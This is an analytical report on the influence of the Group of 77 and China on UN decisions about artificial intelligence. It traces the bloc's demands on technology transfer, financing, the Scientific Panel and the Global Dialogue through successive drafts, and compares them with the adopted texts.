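# How far the Group of 77 and China has shaped UN decisions on artificial intelligence

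## The Group of 77 and how its influence can be judged

The Group of 77 and China is the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. It has more than 130 member states, over two thirds of the UN's membership, and they usually negotiate as one on development, finance and technology. The group took part in negotiating three UN outcomes on artificial intelligence. The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess existing research for the UN. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is an annual meeting of governments and other participants, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set the rules for the Panel and the Dialogue.

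It is hard to establish how much the group shaped these outcomes, because states outside it wanted some of the same things and the group keeps no public record of how it bargains.

### Membership and working method

The Group of 77 dates its founding to 15 June 1964, when 77 developing countries signed a joint declaration at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. It has kept its name but now has 134 members, including high-income countries and some of the poorest in the world. Few countries leave. The Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024) counts five departures since the 1990s, including Mexico, which decided in 2023 to return.

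The chair of the Group of 77 rotates every year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Cuba held it in 2023, Uganda in 2024 and Iraq in 2025. According to the Group's calendar, Uruguay takes over on 14 January 2026. The Compact, the Panel and the first Dialogue therefore each fell under a different chair.

*The Group of 77 and Global Dialogue in the United Nations* (Baumann, Novoselova and colleagues, 2024) is the best guide to how the group works in practice. It draws on interviews with 42 delegates, UN staff and outside experts, held between November 2023 and May 2024. The group always decides by consensus, which in practice means that nobody in the room objects. Attendance matters a great deal because members cannot send in written comments and nobody circulates minutes. Interviewees put the number of members who really take part at ten, fifteen or "less than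 30". Cuba had a staff of 45 in New York, while many other members had five to ten. A delegate from a small country estimated that the group's regular meetings alone would take up half her working week. Limited capacity is an even greater problem on AI. One delegate reportedly complained that he could not argue with his colleagues about it because his capital had sent him neither a position nor an analysis.

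Once members have agreed on a position, one of them, usually a volunteer, negotiates for the whole group. Baumann and colleagues heard that these negotiators have no fallback positions and must return to the full group for each concession. This can help the group in bargaining, but it also favours wording from earlier resolutions, which members have already accepted, over anything new.

China's place in the group is deliberately ambiguous. The group's website lists China as an ordinary member, but the Chinese foreign ministry insists that it is not one, which is why the group's name includes "and China". This lets China shape the group's positions without formally having to follow them. Delegates told Baumann and colleagues that in a decade China had gone from a silent observer to something like a "big brother", working mostly behind the scenes.

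The Group's members do not always take a common position. In the talks on the Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is annexed, they did not negotiate as a group on peace and security or on youth. They did on science, technology and digital cooperation, so for AI there is at least a common position to compare with the results.

### How a UN text is made

The President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators for a large negotiation, usually one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Germany and Namibia led the talks on the Pact for the Future, and Costa Rica and Spain led those on the Panel and the Dialogue. Costa Rica belongs to both the group and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. The co-facilitators gather views, circulate a "zero draft" and revise it after each round. The group's negotiator typically faces counterparts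 from the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, and one who speaks for Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

When the co-facilitators think agreement is near, they can put the text under a silence procedure, which means it stands unless a state objects before a deadline. A state that objects "breaks silence" and reopens the talks. Several members of the group did this in 2023 over the draft that set the scope of the Summit of the Future, where governments were to adopt the Pact.

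Most resolutions pass without a vote. The Assembly adopted about 321 a session in the years after 2015, and only 110 went to a vote in 2018/2019, the most divided session that Baumann and colleagues examined. When a state asks for a vote, a resolution on most subjects needs only a simple majority of those present and voting. With 134 of the 193 members, the group could in theory pass almost any resolution, and its members usually vote together. On average, about 10 per cent of them depart from the group's position in a vote, and about 3 per cent do so when the group has sponsored the resolution.

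The Group of 77 cannot simply vote itself money and technology, because General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations except on the UN's internal affairs. The Assembly can apportion the UN's own budget among member states, though even there the United States pressed in the 1980s for decisions by consensus, so that developing countries could not outvote it. The Assembly cannot order a parliament to fund AI training abroad or make a company hand over a model or a patent, and companies own much of the technology in question. Developed countries can also discourage a vote by signalling that they will ignore the result. Baumann and colleagues call majority votes "typically" pyrrhic victories for this reason. The group's negotiators must choose between weak wording that the states expected to pay will accept and strong wording that those states may ignore.

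The most prominent recent exception is a 2023 resolution on international tax cooperation, a subject developed countries had long kept in the OECD. Nigeria, on behalf of the African states, introduced a text to start talks on a binding UN convention. The United Kingdom proposed deleting the word "convention" and lost by 107 votes to 55. The resolution passed by 125 to 48, and no member of the group voted against it. However, the vote only opened negotiations, and the resulting treaty will bind only the states that join it.

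### What the group has asked for on AI

The group's leaders set out their technology demands in the Group of 77's *Havana Declaration on "Current Development Challenges"* (2023), issued at a summit in Cuba that September. Only one clause in its 47 paragraphs mentions AI, calling for conditions that ensure its "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use". The clause is easy to miss, and Digital Watch's *Havana declaration*, an analysis by a digital policy observatory, reported that the text did not mention AI.

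The demands that matter for AI are in the paragraphs on technology in general. Leaders urged developed countries to provide what UN diplomats call means of implementation: technology transfer, technical assistance, capacity-building (help to gain the skills, institutions and equipment to use and govern a technology), and finance from "new, additional, and predictable resources". They wanted an international technology framework that included the Compact and gave developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies. They rejected technological monopolies and opposed any restriction on developing countries' access to information technology equipment. The last point probably matters more to China, which faces American export controls on chips, and to Cuba, which is under an American embargo, than to most members.

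Four months later, in Kampala, leaders repeated the AI clause word for word in the Group of 77's *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024). They were more specific about technology transfer, asking for it on favourable terms, "including on concessional and preferential terms". The usual wording in UN texts is "on mutually agreed terms", which requires the consent of the technology's holder, and much of the later dispute is about which of these terms to use. The group had already objected during the preparatory talks for the Pact, in a statement on the Pact's technology chapter that called "excessive and negative caveating" of the language on technology transfer unacceptable.

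Equal participation became a prominent demand under Uganda's chairmanship. On 7 February 2024 the Group of 77 (2024) asked for the "full and equal participation of all countries" in decisions on the international governance of AI, and repeated its requests for technology on favourable terms and for capacity-building. The Group's support for a central UN role is more of an inference, because neither summit explicitly demanded that the UN lead on AI. However, both summits linked digital governance to UN processes, and leaders at Kampala asked that governments negotiate the Compact in an "open, transparent and inclusive intergovernmental process".

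The emphasis had shifted by January 2025, when talks on the Panel and the Dialogue opened. Iraq delivered a Group of 77 (2025) statement calling for inclusive participation in the Dialogue on "a strong intergovernmental foundation". In an intergovernmental process governments alone decide, while in a multistakeholder process companies, researchers and civil society take part as well. The group wanted these others to participate but governments to stay in charge. Iraq spoke at length about the digital divide and the lack of skills and infrastructure, but did not ask for finance or technology transfer, perhaps because the talks were about the rules of the two bodies.

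These demands are general. In the technology passages from Havana and Kampala, leaders named no sum and proposed no fund for AI. As a result, language matching the demands is easy to find in adopted texts, and it is unclear what would have counted as a refusal.

### Four levels of influence

The influence of a bloc can be judged at four levels, since it can succeed at one and fail at another. Influence on the agenda means getting a subject discussed, delayed or moved to a different forum. Influence on wording means changing what the text commits states to. Influence on institutions means affecting who sits on the bodies that a decision creates, who appoints those people and whom the bodies report to. Influence on resources can be seen only when money, equipment or know-how arrives.

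The tax resolution illustrates these distinctions. Its sponsors moved the subject from the OECD to the UN (agenda), kept the word "convention" (wording) and obtained an intergovernmental negotiating process (institutions), but the vote itself brought them no revenue. The case also shows the need for care in crediting the group, because the African states drafted the text outside it and relied on the other members to vote for it. The group as such made no statement in the debate.

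The group clearly affected the agenda for the Compact in one way, by delaying it. Governments had planned the Summit of the Future for September 2023 but postponed it, and the Compact with it, by a year at the group's request. Here too, it is doubtful whether the group as a whole should get the credit, because interviewees told Baumann and colleagues that Cuba, as chair, had asked for a halt to the preparations without properly consulting the members.

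### Four tests, and how each can mislead

The simplest test is to compare the group's demands with the adopted text. A match shows that the group got what it asked for, but not that the group was the reason. The demands are also an unreliable baseline, because members water down or block one another's proposals before the group agrees on a position, and some opening demands are deliberately maximal. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a 2023 draft resolution on the UN's development work, which was about a quarter as long as its predecessor and contained 4 decisions instead of 23. After such cuts, negotiators spend their time restoring the old content, and both sides can then claim to have defended the status quo.

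Tracing a phrase through successive drafts is more informative because it shows when the words were added or removed and what they replaced. But drafts rarely show which state proposed an edit, and delegates trade a concession in one paragraph for a gain in another. Drafts can also change for reasons unrelated to the group. References to civil society in drafts of the Pact for the Future grew from one to four between February and July 2024, although the group had no position on the subject because its members disagreed.

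Nobody can observe what governments would have agreed if the group had not existed, so its influence is usually judged against one of two rough substitutes: what the Secretary-General or the developed countries had proposed before the group spoke, or what similar states agreed in forums where the group does not sit. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on AI that the United States and China both sponsored, and Baumann and colleagues credit it with establishing the UN's role in governing the technology. If they are right, the UN would probably have gained some role even without pressure from the group, and the group's influence must be in the details of that role.

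The remaining test is whether anyone carried out what the text promised. For resources, it is the only test that matters. For more than 50 years, UN texts have included a target for developed countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but the Group of 77 noted in the Kampala document that developed countries have never met it. Delivery is still a poor measure of negotiating skill, because donors cut budgets for domestic reasons, new bodies take years to show results, and a programme that does appear might have been created anyway.

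### Who does the judging

Most verdicts on the group come from people with a stake in North-South relations or a professional past in them. The group's own statements are evidence of what it wanted, but weak evidence of what it achieved. The South Centre is a participant as much as an analyst. In its *SC Statement to the G77 Summit, 16 September 2023*, it described itself as an intergovernmental organisation "created by and for developing countries". Leaders at Kampala asked it to strengthen those countries' position in negotiations, and in April 2026 it sent its own proposals to the Dialogue. In *Overview*, Gert Rosenthal, a former Guatemalan ambassador to the UN, credits the group with building consensus and holds that it has helped to bridge the North-South divide and soften inequalities among member states. This judgement concerns the group's general record, not its record on AI.

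Baumann and colleagues are more critical, but they too have a particular vantage point. Two of the four work at a German institute and two for a think tank in Bogotá, and the German development ministry helped to pay for publication. Of their 36 interviews, 16 were with delegates of developed countries and 10 with delegates of the group. Complaints about the group's rigidity come disproportionately from the developed-country delegates who negotiate with it.

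Related research examines whether developing countries do better in universal forums such as the UN or in restricted ones. Vahini Naidu and Danish, in a policy brief on the South Centre's *Global AI Governance* page, argue that the spread of AI forums, from UN processes to small-group and trade-based ones, has produced overlapping agendas and reduced participation from the Global South. They recommend strengthening the processes anchored in the UN. The tax dispute lends this some support, because developing countries took part in the OECD talks and still felt that they had no meaningful say. However, a UN seat gives a small state a vote but not the staff to follow a technical negotiation, so a few better-staffed members speak for it. Larger members can also work through other forums. Interviewees told Baumann and colleagues that India and Brazil seem to prefer the G20, the club of major economies,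 as a forum for leading the Global South.

None of this work measures the group's own influence on the UN's AI decisions. Naidu and Danish write about developing countries and the Global South rather than the group as a bloc with a chair and a negotiator. Baumann and colleagues wrote while the Pact was still in draft, and the seven earlier studies of the group that they cite all appeared by 2023, before any of the three outcomes existed. Research on the General Assembly has relied heavily on voting statistics, which cannot show what a bloc gained or gave up in a text that passed without a vote.

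## Financing, technology transfer and capacity-building in the Global Digital Compact

The General Assembly adopted the Compact by consensus, so the evidence of the group's influence is mostly in the drafts. Comparing these with the group's public comments on several of them shows which of its requests the drafters accepted and how quickly. The drafters readily accepted requests that cost nobody money. On finance and technology transfer, the group mostly ended up with less than the zero draft had offered.

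### The negotiations

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, Anna Karin Eneström and Chola Milambo, co-facilitated the talks, and Uganda spoke for the Group of 77 and China. Consultations lasted about two years, but governments did the hard bargaining from May to September 2024.

On 12 February, before there was a draft to negotiate, the Group of 77 complained that the co-facilitators' issues paper did not mention technology transfer to developing countries, which the group had raised repeatedly. Uganda also insisted that governments drive the process and asked for enough time between readings, since small delegations had to consult experts at home. On 29 February the group added that the UN should lead on AI governance, that the Compact should contain measurable commitments, and that its follow-up should track whether developing countries received the means of implementation.

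Developed countries resisted proposals on technology transfer, intellectual property and preferential finance, all long-standing subjects of North-South dispute. They also favoured a multistakeholder approach to digital governance, whereas developing countries wanted an intergovernmental one centred on the UN. Developed countries objected to new UN bodies, which they thought would duplicate existing ones. The strongest opposition was to a proposed UN office for digital technology, whose work might overlap with that of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology.

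The Group of 77 was cautious about new bodies, however. In its April comments on the zero draft, it wanted states to consider them only where they filled a gap or reinforced existing arrangements, citing their cost and the UN's shortage of cash. It accepted the draft's AI proposals as "a good basis".

The co-facilitators tried to close the talks by circulating a third revision, Rev 3, on 12 July under a silence procedure that ended on 16 July. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024) lists the group among those who broke silence, along with the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Countries on both sides objected, so the break does not show which way the group wanted the text to move. The UN had not published Rev 3, as the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) pointed out, and outsiders know it from a leak.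 Governments resumed talks on the disputed passages in August. At the summit, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact, which the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* describes as an attempt to derail it. The Assembly still adopted the Pact and the Compact on 22 September.

### Technology transfer

Five versions of the *Global Digital Compact* show what happened to the group's two most expensive demands. They are the zero draft, Rev 1 (2024), Rev 2 (2024), the leaked *GDC Rev 3* (2024) and the final text that the Assembly adopted.

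| Version | Technology transfer | Money for AI capacity-building |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, April | Three clauses: one "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", two without conditions | A Global Fund with a target of $100 million at launch in 2025 |
| Rev 1, May | Three clauses, all "on mutually agreed terms"; "voluntary" deleted | The same fund, with an "initial amount" of $100 million |
| Rev 2, June | As in Rev 1 | A fund; no sum in the passages that Surasky quotes |
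| Rev 3, July | Four clauses, all "on mutually agreed terms" | No fund; the Secretary-General may develop "innovative financing options" |
| Adopted text, September | As in Rev 3 | The Secretary-General is to develop "innovative voluntary financing options", taking into account a proposed Global Fund |

In April the Group of 77 called both conditions in the zero draft "unacceptable" and argued that they went beyond the 2030 Agenda, the UN's 2015 development plan. The Group was right about "voluntary" but not about mutual agreement. The Agenda asks for the transfer of environmentally sound technology on favourable, concessional and preferential terms, but adds "as mutually agreed".

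Rev 1 deleted "voluntary", as the group wanted, but against its wishes extended the other condition, that both parties agree, to the two clauses that had been free of it. On technology transfer this looks like a bad trade for the group, because a transfer that both parties must agree to is already voluntary, so deleting the word changed very little. The Group of 77 acknowledged an effort to include several of its key points but reserved judgement until it had read the new draft more closely.

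The group had asked for technology transfer on favourable terms, but the transfer clauses in the adopted Compact promise none. If a health ministry wanted to run a company's diagnostic model on its own servers, preferential terms would give it a better price or licence than a commercial customer gets. Transfer "on mutually agreed terms" requires the company's consent, so the company could ask the full price, offer access only through its own cloud service, or refuse, and still act consistently with the Compact.

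An unconditional clause would have given developing countries a stronger argument in later talks, but not a right to the technology, because the text is not binding.

The group made its main gain on this subject in Rev 3, which added a general principle that states would work in partnership to see that developing countries received the means of implementation they needed. The group had asked for this kind of cross-cutting treatment in April. However, Rev 3 also dropped a sentence from Rev 2 saying that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable" means of implementation. The group could at least have measured a donor's budget against those adjectives. The new principle also assigns the task to all states together, whereas the Havana summit had addressed developed countries. The principle's wording did not change before adoption.

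### From a fund to a list of options

The zero draft instructed the Secretary-General to set up a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies to pay for data sets, computing power, training and AI projects for development. It specified a sum and a date for the fund, but contributions would have been voluntary even in this first draft.

All three were gone by Rev 3, leaving what Surasky calls a "timid invitation" to the Secretary-General to think of financing options. States then strengthened some of this language. In the adopted text they "request" the options, where Rev 3 only invited them, and they mention the Global Fund again. But they also added "voluntary" and cut "especially in developing countries" from the sentence on AI investment.

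The group, which had broken silence in July, may have contributed to the recovery. In August the South Centre (2024) also argued that AI capacity-building should stay in the Compact. Another plausible explanation is the September final report of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a panel of outside experts. The report recommended a global fund, and the adopted text cites that recommendation. Surasky does not list the financing paragraph among the passages most in dispute after July, so it is hard to say who reopened it.

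Leaders at Havana had asked for finance that was "new, additional, and predictable". Voluntary money can be new, but no one can require a donor to add it to existing aid rather than relabel a training programme already in the budget. Recipients also cannot plan on it for long, because donors are free to stop.

Drafts through Rev 3 also called for 50 per cent more funding for development data and 50 per cent more data. The adopted text kept the data target but replaced the funding target with a promise to "scale up predictable financing". Rev 3 had already dropped targets for 80 per cent of people to have basic digital skills and 60 per cent to have intermediate ones. The loss of the skills targets is harder to count as a defeat for the group, since developing countries would have had to do most of the work of meeting them, and in April the group had questioned how the drafters chose their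 targets.

### What the group gained

The strongest evidence of influence is in the changes between the zero draft and Rev 1, which followed within about six weeks of the group's comments. The drafters added:

- the "full and equal participation of all countries" in governing new technologies, close to the group's own phrase from February;
- the effects of new technologies on labour and employment, in the AI chapter;
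- the right to development;
- the specific outcomes of the UN's information society summits in Geneva and Tunis, which the group had wanted as a foundation;
- "North-South" cooperation, where the zero draft had mentioned only South-South and triangular cooperation.

The last of these changes matters because, without it, the text would have encouraged developing countries to share research capacity and computing power among themselves without any mention of sharing by rich countries. The group had made this point in February, when it described South-South cooperation as complementary to help from the North. Others may have asked for some of the same changes, but so many matches between the group's requests and a single revision are unlikely to be a coincidence.

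The group did less well on the UN's role in AI governance. It had asked for a "leading role", but the zero draft described the role as "central", Rev 1 as "vital" and the adopted text as only "important". The adopted text also describes AI governance as multistakeholder. Its commitments on access to technology omit the language the group requested on unilateral coercive measures, the UN term for sanctions imposed by individual states.

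The adopted text is fairly specific about developing countries' capacity-building needs. States undertake to help them "access, develop, use and govern" AI. They encourage partnerships that provide training and access to open models, open training data and computing power, and they promise to use existing UN mechanisms to build skills in high-performance computing. The text gives no quantities for these commitments and does not name any country to pay for them.

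Capacity-building probably did not need the group's help to get into the Compact, because the Assembly had already endorsed it twice. Resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, led by the United States, was on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and resolution 78/311 of 1 July, led by China, was wholly about international cooperation on AI capacity-building. The group evidently saw the American text as a risk, because in February it insisted that talks on an AI resolution should not pre-empt the Compact. The Chinese resolution makes it harder still to judge how much credit the group deserves, because it advanced one of the group's main demands but was led by a single government that formally only associates itself with the group.

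The main institutional result was the commitments to create the Panel and the Dialogue, and the group's effect is clearest in who would take part in them. In the zero draft, the Dialogue would bring together experts from civil society, business, universities and government AI safety institutes, which few developing countries had. In Rev 1, it became a contact group of government officials responsible for AI safety. The adopted version opens the Dialogue to "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", requires "balanced geographic representation" on the Panel, and leaves the rules of both to an "intergovernmental process". These terms are close to what the group had asked for.

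The zero draft had the Panel report every six months and give early warning where necessary, and it made the Dialogue annual. The adopted clauses include none of these provisions. At the summit, Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, speaking for the Group of 77, still welcomed an "Annual Global Dialogue". The Dialogue became annual only under the rules that states agreed in 2025.

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue was the group's idea. The co-facilitators put versions of both into the zero draft in April 2024, and the advisory body recommended both that September, among seven proposals. Most likely, the idea came from the Secretary-General's side, and the group helped it survive the objections of developed countries and then changed the Panel's membership. It is unclear how much the group's support mattered, because developed countries eventually accepted both bodies and nobody has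 published an account of the last weeks of bargaining.

### Verdicts on the Compact

IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy organisation, spoke for itself and the Global Digital Justice Forum at an August consultation on Rev 3 of the draft Compact. Its *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3 of the Global Digital Compact* identified five gaps, the first being silence on a "development financing stimulus". IT for Change also thought the draft left existing arrangements for data largely unchanged. The September changes addressed only a small part of the complaint about financing, because the request for financing options covers only AI and sets no target for public finance.

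Surasky shares the concern about financing. He notes that Rev 3 added references to developing countries' needs, but thinks its cuts to financing left the new principle on means of implementation as little more than a hope. He also argues that the edits to the AI commitments made them less precise or narrower, and so harder to implement, and he feared a "document of good wishes". The adopted AI commitments kept most of those edits, which supports his view. However, the Panel and the Dialogue were created, so this part of the Compact was evidently practicable.

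A third criticism concerns the power of governments. Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist whom Surasky quotes, called the human rights section of Rev 3 "a gift" to any country that wants to evade its obligations. The *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* also raised concerns about human rights and internet governance. The Group of 77 and China had asked for government leadership on digital policy and respect for national sovereignty, so a text closer to its demands might have pleased campaigners for development finance but alarmed campaigners for rights. The two camps overlap, however, as IT for Change also wanted stronger protection of human rights.

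The group's own verdict was milder than any of these. Speaking for the Group of 77, Nabbanja regretted that the Pact fell short on means of implementation for climate action, but she made no such complaint about AI, even though the fund had just been dropped. The group may have been content, or it may not have wanted to disown a text it had joined in adopting minutes before. Some governments were not entirely at ease with the result, and within months they objected to repeating the Compact's language in other resolutions, including one on information technology for development.

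### The money since 2024

The Secretary-General delivered the financing options in July 2025 in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). He sorted countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop frontier models. The poorest need what he called a "minimum irreducible" capacity: some computing power, data, skills and usable models, plus a national strategy and ties to international projects. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

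He proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, ten to thirty times the sum in the zero draft. The fund would move a group of countries up from the lowest tier in two to four years. Spread evenly over the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable, the money would still come to only about $11 million to $33 million each. Donors, UN agencies and other participants, including representatives of recipients, would sit on the fund's steering committee.

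An African summit had already resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, and the European Union had announced €200 billion of investment. But the United Nations report warned that several such announcements did not identify the source of the money. Even if the African fund reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might still get nothing.

Most of the report's options for raising money rely on voluntary contributions. The most novel is a contribution from large technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions", which the report describes as a donation and not a tax. Raising $3 billion would require $30 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $6 trillion at the higher one. The report does not define which transactions count or name a company that has agreed to contribute. Its main precedent is a charge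 on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take more than two decades.

Other options have different drawbacks. AI development bonds would raise money early, but the Secretary-General modelled them on vaccine bonds, which rest on legally binding pledges from donor governments lasting 10 to 20 years, a far stronger commitment than any in the Compact. Creditors could cancel debt in exchange for spending on AI. This would help indebted countries, but they would have to find the money for AI in their own budgets. Mixing public and private investment is likely to work only once a country has basic capacity, as the report acknowledges, so it would be of little use to the countries that need the fund most.

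The UN's implementation tracker lists one milestone for this clause of the Compact (*Objective 5.9*), which is the submission of the Secretary-General's report. The UN has marked it "Completed". The group had asked in February 2024 for follow-up that would monitor the provision of finance and technology, but this entry records only that the report was submitted.

In February 2026 the UN announced a $3 billion target for the Fund, the top of the Secretary-General's range. The target does not oblige any donor to contribute. Later that year the Group of 77 and China complained that the plan for the Dialogue left out the Fund.

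## The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue: demands and results

The talks on the rules of the Panel and the Dialogue lasted eight months in 2025, and Kenya negotiated for the Group of 77 and China. The group proposed a detailed design for each body but got little of either design. It was more successful at blocking proposals it opposed, and it secured more on capacity-building than was offered in the draft it refused to support in June.

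### An IPCC for AI

In February 2025 the Group of 77 proposed a Panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Independent scientists write the IPCC's reports. Government representatives, meeting in plenary, elect a bureau of scientists to oversee the work and approve the summary of each major report line by line. The group wanted the same structure for AI, and in March it defended this structure as a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility".

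The attraction for developing countries is fairly clear, since a government that has approved a finding cannot easily disown it later, and a country with hardly any AI researchers would still have a seat. But governments can also delay or dilute findings they dislike. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, which is hard to reconcile with the group's request for quarterly digests. The group did not say whether its plenary would approve texts, so it may have had a less demanding process in mind. It also wanted the Panel to commission new research, whereas the IPCC only assesses existing studies.

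The table compares the demands in these two statements with resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| The group's demand | Resolution 79/325 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel** | | |
| A plenary of governments and a bureau that states elect | 40 experts in their personal capacity, who elect their own Co-Chairs | Not met |
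| No selection committee | The Secretary-General recommends a list and the Assembly appoints | Met, but without the elections the group wanted |
| Annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports | One annual report, with thematic briefs as the Panel "deems necessary" | Partly met |
| Power to commission studies | Synthesis of existing research only | Not met |
| Fellowships or training | No such programme | Not met |
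| Equitable geographical representation | "Balanced geographic representation"; one Co-Chair from a developing country | Largely met |
| **Dialogue** | | |
| Separate government and multistakeholder tracks | One multistakeholder plenary with a governmental segment | Not met |
| Policy recommendations and shared frameworks | A Co-Chairs' summary each year; government consultations on "common understandings" around the second Dialogue | Partly met |
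| No rotation of venue | Alternates between Geneva and New York | Not met |
| No merging with existing meetings | A separate meeting alongside existing UN conferences | Largely met |
| **Both** | | |
| No high-level review | The Assembly "may" decide on their continuation when it reviews the Compact | Partly met |
| Transparent funding | Existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions that donors make public | Met |

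Governments can question the Panel's Co-Chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year, but they have no vote on what the Panel writes. The resolution partly protects them against a Panel drawn from a few rich countries by allowing no more than two members of the same nationality, so the 40 seats must go to at least 20 nationalities.

The group had argued that moving an annual meeting from place to place would make it harder for developing countries to take part. A government with staff in only one of the two cities must now pay for travel every second year. Whether the group got what it wanted on merging meetings is more debatable. In February it wanted the Dialogue to align with "key UN meetings", and in March it rejected combining existing ones. Holding the Dialogue next to another conference fits the first position and does not clearly contradict the second.

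The Assembly gave neither body its own budget. The Secretary-General must find staff "within existing resources", and the resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute, including towards travel for participants from developing countries. An AI company could therefore help pay for a body that assesses its products, though it would have to do so openly. In these two statements the group had asked for transparency about funding but not for guaranteed money, which is odd because it had spent two years asking for predictable finance. It had also suggested a dedicated office to coordinate the work, but the United Nations (2026) assembled a joint secretariat for the Dialogue from four existing offices and agencies.

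### The committee that disappeared

The co-facilitators kept the idea of a selection committee for a while despite the group's objection. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, an account by the civil society project CADE, describes Rev 1 of 15 May 2025, under which a 20-member Independent Appointment Committee would choose the Panel. The Secretary-General would appoint half of the committee, and a new "Plenary on AI" would elect the other half from states' nominees. The Plenary, a subsidiary of the General Assembly, would also meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input.

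Rev 1 thus included a weak version of the government plenary the group wanted and the committee it opposed. Rev 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* dropped both. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend a "closed list" and the Assembly would appoint the people on it.

The group had publicly demanded the committee's removal, so it probably deserves part of the credit. But it had wanted elections by member states, so it probably did not ask for the Secretary-General to draw up the list. It also had no obvious reason to want the Plenary removed. Developed countries did have a reason, since they had resisted new UN bodies in the talks on the Compact. Each side may have given up the part that the other disliked, but the drafts alone cannot confirm such a trade.

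Later changes to the appointment clause were more favourable to governments. Rev 2 and Rev 3 provided for "due consideration" of nominations from member states and from others. Rev 4 omitted both references, and the final text restored only the one to nominations from states. The group listed participation in nominations among its priorities when the Assembly adopted the resolution, so it is a plausible source of the last edit, but governments outside the group also had an interest in it.

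### Capacity-building and later government talks

The group's influence is easier to see after Rev 2. *Final Stretch, High Stakes*, published on 17 June 2025 by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, reported that the group was not in a position to support that draft and wanted more help for developing countries in making their own AI policies. Rev 2 had listed "capacity gaps" as a topic for the Dialogue without elaborating. The United Nations text of Rev 3 expanded this into a passage on access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing, and added a paragraph on help from UN agencies. Rev 3 also added "balanced geographic representation" and the rule that donors make their contributions public.

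The sequence of refusal and revision is good evidence that the group's pressure worked, but not that the group won much. The computing passage largely repeats a promise from the Compact, which made it easy for developed countries to accept. The paragraph on UN agencies resembles the 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building that China led, so China may have been the main force behind it. The paragraph's wording also became weaker. In Rev 3 the Assembly "decides" that the two bodies' work "shall contribute" to agencies' efforts, but in the final text it only encourages the agencies to take that work into consideration, within their existing resources.

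The group also wanted the Dialogue to produce policy, and the provision for later talks among governments changed in every draft:

- Rev 1 provided for consultations on a declaration that the General Assembly would adopt.
- Rev 2 offered only a chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review of the Compact.
- Rev 3 called for consultations on a full General Assembly resolution before that review.
- Rev 4, in the United Nations text, called for "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration, which companies and other stakeholders could also endorse.
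- Final paragraph 8 asks the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings".

"Consultations" commit governments to less than "negotiations", and a common understanding has no defined form, so it could be a page of principles or a list of topics. But unlike Rev 2, paragraph 8 gives governments their own process with a product at the end. This is closer to the group's position than to that of Global Partners Digital, which had urged states to avoid outcomes that governments alone negotiate. Since the drafts do not show who asked for each version, the group can reasonably claim to have helped preserve a government process, but not to have written paragraph 8.

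The clause on reviewing the two bodies softened at the same time. In Rev 2 they "shall be reviewed" in 2027, while from Rev 3 onwards the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue their terms of reference. The change suits the group, which had opposed any high-level review and later stressed continuity. But the new wording also draws states' attention to the option of letting the Panel or the Dialogue lapse.

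### Rival readings of the resolution

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but that nobody should mistake this for willingness to compromise on its core priorities. It listed capacity-building first, then participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework.

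This claim depends on which priorities count as core. In March the group presented the government plenary, the elected bureau and the two-track Dialogue as "key positions". Its August list of priorities included none of them and was much closer to what the resolution contains. It is fair to call this flexibility, but the group gave up the main features of its design.

The European Union stressed different parts of the same text. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark said on the EU's behalf that the bloc had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's multistakeholder character. The adopted structure has both features, so the EU has a stronger claim than the group to have shaped the design of the institutions. The EU also presented the two bodies as a form of capacity-building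 in themselves, through shared knowledge and experience, though this form costs much less than the kind the group had in mind.

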